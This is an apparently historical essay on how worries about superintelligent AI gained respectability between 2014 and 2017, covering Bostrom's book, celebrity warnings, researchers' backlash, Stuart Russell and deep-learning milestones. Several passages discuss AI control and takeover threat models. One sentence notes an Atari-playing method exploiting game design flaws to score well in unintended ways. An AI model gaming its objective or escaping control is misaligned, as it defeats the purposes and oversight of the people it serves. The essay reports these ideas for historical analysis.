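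The effect of Bostrom's credentials is also hard to separate from the effect of the book's quality. A university press and hundreds of references signal that a book is careful, but Brundage, who had read the earlier work, thought *Superintelligence* was in fact more careful than what came before it. Comparing it with an equally good book by someone with no university post would settle the question, but nobody had written one. Most likely, Bostrom's position got the book reviewed and its contents kept some of its readers.

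### How people received it

The book sold well for a dense work of philosophy. It reached 17th place on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014, and according to Oxford's case study, it sold more than 250,000 copies and was translated into 31 languages. Those totals date from about 2020, so they overstate how many people had read it by 2017. The case study's figure of over seven million for an online audience appears to be the number of plays of Bostrom's TED talk.

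Newspaper reviewers mostly treated Bostrom and his book with respect, though neither *The Economist*'s reviewer nor *The Guardian*'s was convinced that the danger was close. *The Economist*'s reviewer thought that much of the book was speculation, but that the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thinking even if it seemed remote. *The Guardian*'s reviewer recalled the failed predictions of the 1960s but advised against dismissing the possibility. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

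The discussion on Edge.org, a website where prominent scientists and writers debate, gives a better idea of how far the argument itself had spread. It began in November 2014 with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the fear of superintelligence to religion, with its all-powerful being and its end of days. More practically, he argued that if someone invents a cheap drone that can kill people, it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system send the drones out, because the harm comes from the drones. In his view, worrying about the AI avoids the harder political problem of controlling the weapons.

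Eighteen others contributed comments, and many of them seem not to have read the book. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) goes through the errors. The physicist Lee Smolin wrongly thought the whole case rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, and objected that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it. Bostrom uses that same claim, the orthogonality thesis, as a premise. MIRI's answer to Lanier was that muscles aren't the reason people dominate the planet. This is a fair reply about a superintelligence, although Lanier was right that no existing program was close to being one.

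Stuart Russell made a similar complaint in a comment that appeared later than the others. He thought many contributors were answering weak arguments about Moore's law or evil robots and ignoring the better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom. He then restated the problem in terms familiar to engineers. If a system optimises a function of many variables, but its objective mentions only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

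John Brockman, Edge's editor, named *Superintelligence* in his introduction to Lanier's conversation as one of the things informing it. But news coverage of Musk and Hawking had provoked Lanier's remarks. Two months later, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the site asked its contributors a question about thinking machines, and the prompt used "Superintelligence" as a term with Bostrom's name beside it. Nearly 200 of them sent essays. The book had evidently given educated people a word and a reason to argue well before most of them knew Bostrom's argument.

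AI researchers were the most hostile readers. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Oren Etzioni, whose poll of AAAI fellows later caused much argument, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" but conceded that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions.

Others dismissed the book simply because it was philosophy. Wilks objected more specifically that Bostrom called the technology dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of how it worked. He had no objection to philosophers who studied AI's methods and found fault with them, as Hubert Dreyfus had done. Joseph Weizenbaum had warned people about his chatbot ELIZA in the 1970s, Wilks remarked, "but at least he built it first". Bostrom did write very little about how actual systems worked. He would have replied that his argument was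 meant to hold for any sufficiently capable system, however people built it, but researchers whose systems could barely guide a robot through a door had some reason to find that unhelpful.

### Whom did the book move?

Several of the most important people were worried before the book came out. Russell spoke about the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article warning that the long-term effect of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Some months before the book came out, DeepMind's founders had already insisted on an ethics board as a condition of selling the company to Google. Bostrom was still relevant, since the four scientists named his institute, FHI, as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem. But that influence must have come from the institute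 and his earlier work, because the book wasn't out yet.

Musk is the usual example of someone the book converted, but it can't have started his worry about AI unless he saw an advance copy. The news report that Brockman cites for Musk's and Hawking's fears is dated 21 June 2014, almost two weeks before the book went on sale. Musk did read the book, and recommended it to his Twitter followers within about a month of publication. PopMatters' *There’s a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book* attributes his warnings to it, and MIRI thought at the time that both his comments and Hawking's drew heavily on it.

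Musk also did not mention the book when he explained OpenAI's origins in court in 2026, at least according to reporters' summaries of his evidence. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he traced the company to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. He was suing OpenAI at the time and had reasons to tell the story that way. Still, the evidence suggests that Bostrom gave Musk a fuller argument for something he already believed, and a respectable book to cite when people asked why. This was valuable because Musk had a far larger audience than the book.

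There is better evidence that the book changed donors' minds, since the head of Open Philanthropy named it as one of the things that convinced him AI risk was important. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which set out Open Philanthropy's early thinking, recommends the book to interested readers, but suggests two informal posts by the blogger Tim Urban for people who might prefer something shorter. Oxford's case study also quotes members of the public whom Bostrom persuaded, including one who wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. The university chose those quotations, so they show that such readers existed but not that there were many.

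The book explains much less of the subject's new respectability among AI researchers, and it may even have done some harm there. Khatchadourian found that by 2015 a growing number of them suspected there were profound questions worth addressing, but that it was hard to take a middle position publicly, partly because of the "polarized atmosphere" the book had helped create. When Bostrom spoke to leading AI researchers at the Royal Society that year, he avoided talking about existential risk and opened by assuring them that he wasn't against the technology.

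The survey by Grace and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. Two years after Bostrom's book was published, machine-learning researchers were much more receptive to Russell's brief argument than to the argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom had made both arguments, and they doubted the one most closely associated with him.

People at MIRI don't seem to have thought at the time that Bostrom's book had won over the field, though they had more reason than anyone to hope so. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) mentions as good news that Musk, Gates and Altman were citing the book. But the MIRI researcher who wrote the piece went to the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, six months after the book came out, expecting AI researchers to dispute that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk at all. He was surprised when they didn't, and he dated the turning point to that meeting.

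## Whose endorsement counted, celebrities' or AI researchers'?

Famous people did a great deal to get newspapers to cover AI risk and to make AI researchers discuss it. They did much less to persuade the researchers, some of whom dismissed the warnings because the people giving them had never worked on AI. Endorsements from AI researchers carried more weight inside the field. Stuart Russell's probably carried the most, although some deep-learning researchers discounted even his.

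### The warnings

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek used a new Johnny Depp film to discuss AI in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which was circulating by late April of that year. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than human brains do, and that machines able to improve their own design could bring about an "explosive transition". They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people wouldn't just promise to leave the lights on, yet that was more or less how the world was treating AI. They wanted more research, and complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing any.

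Russell was the only AI researcher among the four authors, but The Independent named only Hawking in the headline when it ran the article on 1 May. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell also had ties to the cause they were endorsing. All three sat on the advisory board of one of the four institutes, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to the University of Cambridge (2014), and Tegmark had just helped to found another, FLI. The notes about the authors under the article didn't mention either connection.

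Musk followed on 3 August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quotes a gloomier tweet from the same day, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is a small program that starts a much bigger one.

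On 24 October, Musk spoke at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Silicon Republic, an audience member asked him about AI, and he guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat". He compared developing it to "summoning the demon", where the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon. He also called for international regulation (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*).

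Hawking gave his best-known warning on 2 December 2014, when he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He thought it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He was answering a question about the new software that helped him communicate, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

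Bill Gates followed on 28 January 2015, during a Reddit question-and-answer session. He said he expected machines to take over many jobs first, and to become intelligent enough "to be a concern" a few decades later. He didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. But he had told an interviewer the week before that he didn't want to stop or slow the technology, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). In that interview he placed himself closer to Musk and Bill Joy than to Google.

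The press tended to treat these people as one camp, although Musk wanted regulation, Gates didn't want to slow anything down, and the four scientists asked for research. Three of the most quoted remarks were short answers to questions, with little room for an argument. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that clever people were frightened of AI, but not why a machine without malice might be dangerous.

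### What the attention did

Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book shows how quickly fame could help. Thousands of people retweeted or favourited it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'* treats Musk's prominence as a reason not to dismiss the warning as science fiction. Two days after the tweet, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that news outlets covering it had named FHI and CSER as among the few centres studying the problem. Neither centre existed when Joy published his warning in 2000, which may partly explain why his fame achieved so little compared with Musk's. By 2014, reporters who took the worry seriously had researchers they could call.

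The publicity also drew in AI researchers who might not otherwise have discussed the subject. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, spent much of 2015 giving the academic view in articles, on video and on the radio. Oregon State University's *EECS’s Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015) links this to the remarks by Gates, Hawking and Musk. In 2009, AAAI had taken up the long-term future of AI on its own president's initiative, but by 2015 the media were asking about it.

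Khatchadourian thought that institutes like CSER gave Bostrom's ideas an "additional gloss of respectability" in early 2015, because the people speaking up were no longer just former transhumanists. His example is Martin Rees, the astrophysicist who co-founded CSER. Rees was a highly respected scientist, but he wasn't an AI researcher either. He was also cautious, writing that January that nobody knew where to draw the line between what may happen and what will remain science fiction.

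In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett, a hostile critic, later argued that AI safety was largely the work of cosmologists who write popular science, along with some wealthy industrialists, and had not grown out of the worries of engineers in machine-learning laboratories. This is unfair to the few AI researchers who had been worried for years, but Impett had a point about the style of argument. He complained that Tegmark recognised no limits except the laws of physics and dismissed the practical difficulty of building anything. The 2014 article had argued in the same way. Physicists naturally ask what the laws of nature allow, but AI researchers had spent their careers on things that were physically possible and still didn't work.

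### The backlash

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, made that objection in January 2015. He told Popular Science that computer scientists know something possible in principle can be impossible in practice, because adding resources to a system doesn't make its abilities explode. He had contributed to FLI's open letter that month, but said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that "a few people" could look into it.

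The article in which he appeared, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much harsher. It called Musk and Hawking "the collective voice of AI panic" and accused reporters of recycling the two men's quotations instead of interviewing people who worked on AI. The complaint about the coverage was fair. But the article needed an update because Musk had just announced that he was funding research through FLI, which was evidently more interested in superintelligence than the article had suggested.

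Popular Science returned to the subject after Gates's remarks with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which set the celebrities against "genuine A.I. researchers, people who grapple with making systems that work at all". The magazine found that Vicarious, an AI start-up in which Musk had invested to keep an eye on the technology, was doing nothing about superintelligence. Musk had written that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety". The magazine offered its finding as evidence that there was nothing to worry about, although a worried reader could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion.

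Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, supplied the most famous line of the backlash. He had earlier worked on AI at Google and had taken part in the 2009 panel. In a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to keep AI from becoming evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about it now.

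Ng thought human-level AI was so far away because translation programs had processed far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that the human brain must learn in a very different way, and that researchers would need new ideas to match it. He said dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off and that he didn't know how to work on it productively, but he didn't say it was impossible.

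By March 2016, Ng had shortened this to "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as quoted in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). The short version is more memorable but much less informative. The comparison holds only if human-level AI is extremely remote, and many of Ng's colleagues didn't think it was. The median respondent in Bostrom's poll gave even odds of it by 2050. Ng's other claim, that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem, was harder to answer in early 2015, because there was little technical research to point to. Ng also spoke of AI "turning evil", which isn't what Bostrom or Russell feared.

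Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research and a pioneer of deep learning, had stated his main objection before any of the celebrities spoke. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), published that February, he said that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence, but that he didn't believe in the "singularity", a runaway rise in machine intelligence. He explained that growth that levels off looks exponential at first, and that futurists leave out the friction that slows it down. He compared AI research to driving fast in thick fog along what seems to be a highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end.

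LeCun also objected that most of those who asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists". He objected to the publicity too. In 2013 he had written that hype had "killed AI" four times in five decades, so he had reason to dislike talk of imminent superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful. He later told Quora users that humanity "would have to be very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat, according to City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, found him just as sceptical in April 2017.

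The worry about funding came up again in January 2016, when a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gave its annual "Luddite Award" to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had received 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF (2016) singled out Musk and Hawking. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither was a Luddite and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk, but he complained that frightening policymakers and the public would reduce support for research.

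The award was a publicity stunt and persuaded few people who weren't already irritated. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, called the whole exercise "dumb". But the award shows how prominent the subject had become, since nobody had thought to give the Singularity Institute an award of this kind.

### The demand for real experts

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the critics kept changing what they asked for. In his May 2015 post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he recalled that when he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed it besides "random Internet crackpots". Then Hawking, Musk and Gates said they were concerned, along with many academics and investors. He complained that the critics now dismissed them because they weren't real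 experts in AI.

Alexander was answering Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft manager, who had made this point in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Naam quoted LeCun, Ng and two others who were unimpressed by the warnings. Oren Etzioni said that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy and assuming that a clever computer would have a will of its own. Michael Littman of Brown University took seriously the possibility that automated traders might crash the economy, but not the idea that computers might suddenly wake up and turn on people. Neither remark addresses the paperclip story, in which the machine only pursues the goal it was given.

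The change in standards was less unreasonable than Alexander made it sound. Different people may have dismissed cranks in 2007 and Hawking in 2015, and an AI researcher knows more than a cosmologist about how hard it is to build AI. But skill at building present systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting what much more capable ones would do. Naam's four quotations also couldn't show what the field as a whole believed.

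Alexander replied with his own list. To qualify, someone had to be a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers, or a very well-respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements supporting a singularity arriving fairly soon "and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". He named ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good.

The list includes prominent researchers such as Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. But the "and/or" in the last criterion also let in people who expected superintelligence without especially fearing it. Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Marcus Hutter, in the passage Alexander quotes, describes how a society of artificial minds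 might evolve and hardly discusses whether people could control it. Going by the quotations, about six of the ten saw a serious danger. For one of the six, Murray Shanahan, the evidence is mainly the publisher's description of a book that hadn't come out yet.

The list does show that some researchers were worried well before the celebrities spoke. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, and that saying so meant "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles. David McAllester, a respected machine-learning researcher, thought it certain that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous". He had chaired the 2009 panel's group on long-term control, so even the panel that reported "overall skepticism" had put someone who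 wasn't sceptical in charge of its most relevant group. Musk and Hawking can't have persuaded these researchers, but they made it much more likely that someone would look for them.

One commenter on the blog raised a problem with any such list, comparing AI researchers who believe in superintelligence to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since optimists about a subject are more likely to make a career of it. Alexander answered that critics couldn't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because then there would be nobody left to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but then sceptics would have no authorities to cite either and would have to argue about the danger itself. The list also wasn't independent of the cause it supported, since Alexander thanked people at MIRI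 and FLI for helping with it.

Alexander ended by claiming that the two sides barely disagreed. In his account, sceptics and believers both thought that a couple of bright people should start working on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and they differed mainly in which point they emphasised.

He had good evidence for this. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it", just as biologists had set up ethics panels before genetic engineering was common. Eric Horvitz, whom the press often quoted as a voice of calm, thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. A blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) confirms that LeCun and Etzioni had both signed FLI's open letter.

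But they had agreed only to a very small request. LeCun thought the danger very unlikely, whereas Russell thought success in AI would bring huge risks unless researchers acted, and the two could support the same modest programme for different reasons. Ng didn't want to work on the problem at all. Alexander admitted serious differences over how quickly to act, which depended largely on whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react. He also saw little sign that most researchers with opinions had understood that possibility. In effect, he had found that leading sceptics would accept work on the subject and might give it some resources, though they hadn't agreed that the danger was serious.

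### Stuart Russell

Nobody could credibly say that Russell didn't understand AI. He had written more than 200 papers, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), and Alexander noted that 1,200 universities used his textbook, so a large share of his potential critics had learned the subject from him. He had also committed himself early. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as already on CSER's advisory board, months before Musk's first tweet about AI risk.

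He argued that AI was likely to succeed and that unconstrained success would bring huge benefits and huge risks, so researchers should ask now how to get the benefits and avoid the risks. He presented this to colleagues as a matter of professional competence. Nuclear fusion researchers regard containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their own field, rather than an ethical issue for someone else to handle, and he expected control to become as central to AI. AI researchers could accept this more easily than talk of demons, because it treated safety as part of building AI well.

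Russell used an example from nuclear physics to answer those who said the danger was centuries away. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, declared that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the missing breakthroughs in AI could also come overnight.

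This is a good reply to Ng, since it shows that an expert's confidence that something is impossible can be very weak evidence. It doesn't show that AI was close. Few people have an insight like Szilard's, and nuclear power still needed years of engineering after his. Russell's argument didn't depend on AI being close, though. In a reply that Sophos quotes, he compared people who said that human-level AI might never arrive to someone driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol.

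Russell, who was well connected in the field, also reported that senior people in AI who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If he was right, some of the field's apparent indifference was reluctance to speak. But Russell didn't name these people or say how many there were, and colleagues may have been partly polite when talking to a famous professor about an issue he cared about. The anonymous surveys make his report more believable, since they also found more concern than the public statements suggested.

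Even Russell's credentials didn't persuade everyone. David Krueger, who was entering deep learning at about this time, recalls that researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that preceded modern machine learning. Krueger had hoped that Russell's support would settle whether serious people were worried. Instead, the standard had shifted again, from AI researchers to the right kind of AI researchers. This is one person's memory of one part of the field, and Krueger was on Russell's side, but it fits the period. Deep learning was suddenly producing the best results, after years in which the rest of the field had treated its practitioners as outsiders and underrated them. Russell's argument about badly specified objectives didn't depend on the method used to build a system, so the label was a poor reason to ignore it.

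The people who could have met this last demand were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. Krueger remembers all three playing the danger down, though he says Bengio soon came to think it a valid concern that a few people should study. At the Royal Society in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI before 2070. But when Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control it, Hinton answered that less intelligent things don't have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Evidently he doubted that AI would come soon much more than he doubted that it would be dangerous. He and Bengio eventually warned the public, while LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears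 of existential threat are overblown* reports. By then Hinton had left Google to speak more freely.

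## Did advances in deep learning make the difference?

Reporters wanted to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun because deep learning had started to work. Between 2012 and 2017 it produced a series of results that many researchers had thought were years away, and these results may be what made AI risk respectable. The argument for AI risk assumes that people may succeed in building machines more capable than themselves. Someone who expected AI to stay clumsy for centuries could accept everything Bostrom and Russell wrote about badly specified goals and still see no reason to work on the problem. The new results made it easier to believe that people could build such machines, but gave no direct reason to think the machines would be hard to control, so a researcher could become more excited about AI without becoming more worried.

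### What the programs could do

The best-known result came from ImageNet's annual image-recognition contest, which began in 2010. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs labelled by hand. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and it made an error only if all five were wrong.

Nobody entered a deep-learning program in the contest's first two years, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which learned directly from the colour values of the pixels. It got 16.4% of the photographs wrong. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, got 26.2% wrong, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. In *ImageNet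 Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers called 2012 a "turning point", and the vast majority of the next year's entries used deep networks.

| Year | Error of the winning program | Deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | No |
| 2011 | 25.8% | No |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Yes |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Yes |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Yes |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Yes |

A trained human gets about 5% wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so the 2015 winner did better than a person. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the contest rewarded skills such as telling similar breeds of dog apart. Researchers were more surprised by how little theory the improvement had needed. Khatchadourian attributes it mainly to large amounts of data and cheap video-game processors, and reports that a respected minority in the field began to wonder whether better hardware would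 make other abandoned ideas work too.

DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis had co-founded to build general AI, used deep learning to choose actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a program that learned seven video games for the Atari 2600, a games console from around 1980. It received the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible moves. Nobody told it the rules. For each move, a network estimated how many points would eventually follow, and training pushed the estimates towards agreement with this rule:

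value of a move = points gained now + γ × value of the best next move

The factor γ is below one, so points further in the future count for less. When the two sides of the equation differed, the program adjusted the network to bring them closer. It trained on moments drawn at random from its past play, because consecutive screens are so alike that learning from them in order can make the estimates badly wrong.

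DeepMind's program beat every earlier method on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Few people had expected this approach to work so well. A program called TD-Gammon had mastered backgammon in a similar way two decades earlier, but similar attempts at chess, Go and draughts did less well. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice made the program explore. DeepMind also used the same network design and settings for every game. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, February 2015) described a larger test in which the program beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

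The Atari-playing program was more relevant to AI risk than an image classifier, because it chose actions to maximise a score. Mnih and colleagues mention in passing that an earlier method had learned to exploit design flaws in several Atari games, a harmless case of a system scoring well on its stated goal in a way nobody intended. But the program was far from dangerous. Hassabis acknowledged that it still failed at long-range planning and at tasks that needed knowledge of the world. A few of the games remained difficult, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

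### The sale of DeepMind

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014, weeks after the Atari results, that it was buying DeepMind. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) reported a price between $400 million and $500 million. DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee the research as it came closer to general AI, and they barred Google from ever using their work for espionage or defence.

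The board made outsiders curious about what the founders feared. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. They admitted that some of the speculation might be "busybody gossip". Still, the sale showed that some people inside the field worried about AI, because founders with some of its most admired results had made the board a condition of a very large deal.

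Hassabis had also been worried before the results came in. In *The control key* (2023), he recalls meeting Elon Musk in 2012 and visiting him at his rocket factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. This warning probably did more to start Musk's worry than Bostrom's book did. Musk therefore heard about the danger from someone who was trying to build the technology but did not yet have much to show for it.

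The promised oversight seems to have achieved little. A passage quoted in a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, describes a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI as a rival. The book presents this as a double-cross, and Hassabis presumably saw it that way too.

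### AlphaGo

DeepMind's next famous program played Go, a board game that had been hard for computers for decades. Go has more than a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) times as many possible lines of play as chess, so a program can't win by checking them all. Good play also seems to depend on judgement. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes an old assessment that the game's principles are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". AlphaGo used deep networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, so it had far fewer lines to search.

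In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in a closed-door match in London, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. No program had beaten a professional before, and the best earlier ones had played like strong amateurs. Google Research's *AlphaGo* cites predictions that a victory over one of the world's elite players was at least ten years away. Google had a reason to stress the difficulty, but David Fotland, who had written his own Go program and wasn't involved in AlphaGo, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

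*Game over?* (2016) reports that Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, was confident before his match against AlphaGo that he could win "at least this time". In March 2016 he lost four of the five games. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* quotes Ke, who had already concluded from the program's style that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". For people who took superintelligence seriously, this was an example, limited to one board game, of a machine moving quickly through the range of human ability and past the top of it.

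Some people were less surprised by AlphaGo. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) thought it debatable whether AlphaGo was a major leap, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had put into it. He ran Open Philanthropy and was arguing that AI deserved more attention, so he had no reason to play the result down.

### Which results came early enough?

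Google announced AlphaGo's match with Fan in January 2016, a year after FLI's open letter and shortly after the founding of OpenAI, so the match can't explain why so many AI researchers signed the letter. The earlier results on image recognition and Atari games can explain it, as can the sale of DeepMind. But when the letter appeared, the best ImageNet winner still made more mistakes than a trained human, and DeepMind had not yet published its results on 49 Atari games. None of these results can explain why newspaper coverage of AI began to climb in late 2009.

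The letter itself relied on progress in AI, but cautiously. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) opens with a "broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily". In the announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) changed this to "rapid progress". When FLI answered questions about the letter, it cited image and voice recognition mainly to show that AI already raised questions for society. For superhuman AI, it relied instead on the lack of agreement about when it would come and on many experts' belief that it might come fairly soon. A signatory could accept that recognition programs had improved a great deal without seeing them as a step towards superintelligence.

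AlphaGo's victory over Lee could have influenced later events in 2016, including the White House workshops and the survey by Grace and colleagues, since both took place soon afterward. But it evidently did little to bring senior researchers' forecasts forward. Nobody who answered Etzioni's poll, sent out the same month as the match, expected superintelligence within ten years.

### Whom did the progress persuade?

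Stuart Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the colleagues he had talked to saw "examples of progress they just didn't expect". His example was a four-legged robot that kept its balance when one of its designers kicked it. That robot probably owed more to years of work on control and mechanics than to deep learning, so deep learning wasn't the only source of surprise.

Tom Mitchell, who held a chair in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, said the distance to human-level AI depended on how many mechanisms the brain uses. If it is a million separate tricks that evolution produced one at a time, such as one for smell and another for faces, human-level AI is very far away, but if it runs on a couple of dozen general mechanisms, researchers might find them all. The results mattered because computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks. Mitchell said he no longer felt, as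 he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes", although he still didn't know how to put the pieces together.

Karnofsky made the same distinction in May 2016, and it affected what Open Philanthropy did. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave the expert surveys little weight because he believed most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about what deep learning had achieved and which problems remained.

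Those discussions persuaded Karnofsky that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. His evidence included progress on ImageNet, Atari, Go and speech recognition, where the error rate on a standard set of telephone calls had fallen from about 24% to about 8% in four years. None of the remaining problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, unlike growing meat from stem cells, which he gave at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

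This is the clearest case of technical progress changing an important decision, but the reasoning behind it was hard to check. Karnofsky said that his advisers were close friends, relatively junior and not representative of the field, and that he couldn't expect to convince outsiders because the view rested on many undocumented conversations. GiveWell had recorded in August 2015 that informal discussions of the subject went back several years, so progress did not create his interest. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas even if he had thought transformative AI less likely to come soon, but with a lower priority.

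Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the inventors of deep learning, all played down the danger in these years. If progress alone had been enough to make people worry, they should have been among the first. One possible reason they weren't is that the results surprised them least. They had believed in neural networks while, in their own words, most of the field had "largely forsaken" the kind used for images, so ImageNet confirmed what they already thought. They also knew in detail what the networks couldn't do, and they had little reason to welcome the suggestion that their success was a threat.

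Hinton was pessimistic about AI because he feared how people would use it. He told Bostrom in 2015 that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", and explained that political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. He believed intelligence agencies were already trying to abuse similar methods.

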